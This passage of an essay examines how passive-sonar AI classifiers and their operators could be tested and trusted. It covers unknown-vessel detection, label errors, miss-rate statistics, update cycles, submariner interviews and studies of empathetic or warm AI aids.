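Pfau, a US Navy submariner then teaching at the Naval Academy, sets out in *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI* what navies would need to build a good classifier for passive sonar. He points out that ships will meet vessels that were not in the training recordings, and that the classifier must be able to tell known vessels from unknown ones. He suggests Bayesian neural networks, which use a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. If those weights give very different answers, the display can warn the operator that the sound may be unfamiliar.

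An acceptance test should check whether the aid correctly answers "unknown" for classes of vessel that were not in its training data. Testers could leave whole classes out of training and count how often it does so. Even for the familiar classes, they would need different ships in the training and test sets.

They would also need recordings from different places and seasons. Pfau cites a study of a related task, identifying the type of seabed from a moving sound source. Accuracy in that study varied by up to 20 percent depending on how the speed of sound changed with depth. Pfau wants every recording to include details of the conditions and the sensor, so that engineers can see which conditions are missing.

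The test labels have to be right as well. Pfau notes that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, were wrong. A perfect classifier tested against labels with that many mistakes would score only 94%, while one that had learned the labellers' mistakes could score above its true accuracy.

Testing an aid takes a long time because submarines are rare. If an aid's true miss rate is m, its chance of detecting all n submarines in a test is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives roughly 3/n, the highest miss rate that testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence after a perfect result. An aid that detects the submarine in all 30 of 30 independent encounters (not 30 clips of one submarine) could therefore still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. If one contact in 100 is a submarine, an operator would have to work through about 3,000 contacts to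 meet 30 submarines, which would take 25 to 38 hours at Amick's pace.

It would be cheaper to measure the aid's own hit rate on a collection with many submarines and use a smaller, realistic trial to observe how operators behave when submarines are rare. Both tests are needed because the first would not show the effects of boredom on a long watch, and the second would contain too few submarines to measure the miss rate precisely.

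### Testing the operator and the aid together

The human trial should compare operators alone, the aid alone and the two together on similar contacts. Counting acceptances of correct and incorrect advice separately would show where any gain or loss came from. Testers could then repeat the trial with a deliberately degraded version of the aid. Operators with calibrated trust would soon accept fewer of its labels. If operators kept accepting as many as before, a good result with the better version would be weak evidence of how they would cope in unfamiliar waters.

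Updates complicate testing with operators. According to Pfau, the US submarine force receives new sonar hardware and software on a two-year cycle, which he thinks may be too slow for machine learning. Submarines also have little bandwidth for receiving large files, so some updates may have to wait until the submarine is in port. A two-year cycle leaves time for a full trial with operators, but there would be no time for one if models were retrained in minutes, as SensorMAX allows.

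One compromise would be to run each new version automatically on a fixed set of recordings and tell operators which classes had improved or got worse. An operator who learned that accuracy on trawlers had fallen from 90% to 70% would know to rely on the classifier less for trawlers than before. The set would need fresh recordings from time to time, because developers who repeatedly see results from the same recordings tend to adjust the classifier to suit those recordings.

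Official plans put more emphasis on adoption. In February 2026 the US Navy's chief, Admiral Daryl Caudle, issued Fighting Instructions stating that the service must build AI into its readiness and training pipelines and ensure that commanders can reliably use it in operations. The instructions, as quoted in FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026), attribute slow adoption to treating AI "as experimental rather than foundational". These are goals, and binding requirements to test an aid or train its users would have to come from other rules. Wanting to move faster is understandable, but the Patriot shootings show what can happen when crews don't learn about faults that testers have found.

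### What submariners say about trusting machines

Field (2019), a doctoral student at the University of Birmingham, interviewed 27 people about automation, including nine from the Royal Navy's submarine service. Her conference paper, *Trust in Automation*, had funding from BAE Systems, which builds Britain's submarines. It lists as a speaker Paul Bass of BAE Systems, who served in the submarine service for 33 years as a weapon engineer officer and now works on future submarine systems.

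Interviewees repeatedly worried that automation takes away people's independence, and the worry was more noticeable among the submariners. If it affects how operators use the aid, they might reject good labels partly to keep control of the job, and a better accuracy figure would not help much. Asking operators for their own judgement first might help, because it leaves them a real part in the decision. This is only an inference from a small set of interviews, which cannot show how common the worry is.

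Field also found more mistrust of technology that blurs the line between people and machines, such as a navigation device that speaks its directions. This matters because, as she notes, a 2018 Ministry of Defence concept paper had raised the idea of AI avatars. In the accompanying slides from BAE Systems (2019), one interviewee found it easier to forgive a machine than a person, since a person could have gone wrong in thousands of ways and might even have meant harm. Another remarked that teammates fall asleep and miss things. These interviewees may like machines partly because they are unlike colleagues.

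### An aid that responds to the operator's stress

Facino, Vladescu and colleagues, from the University of Bath and the sonar manufacturer Thales, see distrust of AI as a major obstacle in sonar work. In *An underwater passive acoustic serious game to research empathetic artificial intelligence*, they suggest that an aid that recognises and responds to operators' emotions could build trust, improve teamwork and reduce the load on operators.

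To test this, they built a game in which players hunt for submarines that threaten whales. Players see a waterfall display and a spectrogram, listen through headphones, and can change the classifications that an AI proposes. The AI is secretly given every right answer, and the researchers make it worse on purpose, for example by lowering its confidence when two vessels cross paths. They plan to add sensors that measure the player's physical state so that the AI can adapt its support. At least 60 people would play with no AI, a neutral AI and an empathetic one, under low and high workload. The team published this plan in 2024, and no results appear to be public. *Madalin Facino*, a profile from the ART-AI doctoral training centre, now lists trust calibration among the aims of the research.

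Distrust may not be the main problem. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), maritime professionals who tried a collision-avoidance assistant were cautious but not distrustful, and older or more experienced people showed no sign of trusting it less. Where operators do distrust an aid, making it more likeable gives them no new information about when it is wrong, so they could accept more of its incorrect labels as well as more of its correct ones.

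Some evidence from chatbots supports this. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 online participants six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. Participants could check its answers on the web, and the chatbot was either neutral or warm, with emojis and friendly language. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer. It may also have made them more likely to accept right answers, but that effect was not quite statistically significant. Warmth did not significantly change how often participants answered correctly.

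Results from other studies are more mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that warmth did not significantly change people's trust in a chatbot, perhaps because the neutral version already seemed warm. *Human or machine?*, a University of Glasgow thesis, reports that human-like design can raise trust, but that the effect depends on how reliable the AI is, and that people may trust an unreliable AI too much.

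Empathy may have its strongest effect just after a mistake. In *No Hard Feelings*, Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues had 394 people ask a simulated bank's voice assistant about a missing $500. When the assistant kept misunderstanding them, those with an empathetic version were more satisfied (4.34 against 3.36 on average), and their voices did not show the rise in anger that the others' did. One of the researchers works for Hume AI, which supplied the voice system. In sonar, though, an operator's irritation at a wrong label may be part of what makes them check the next one, and an aid that soothed that irritation could make them slower to learn to check. This effect on operators is conjecture, because the experiment did not measure trust or reliance.

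Facino's proposal also contains an idea that doesn't depend on likeability. An aid that detected overload could hold back its less urgent alerts or pass some beams to another operator. This might help even without an empathetic tone, although the aid would sometimes hold back the wrong alert. The planned trial could separate the effect of adapting to workload from the effect of empathy by adding a version that adapts but keeps a neutral tone. Because the researchers control how often the game's AI is wrong, they could also check whether players with the empathetic version still reject its mistakes as its error rate rises.
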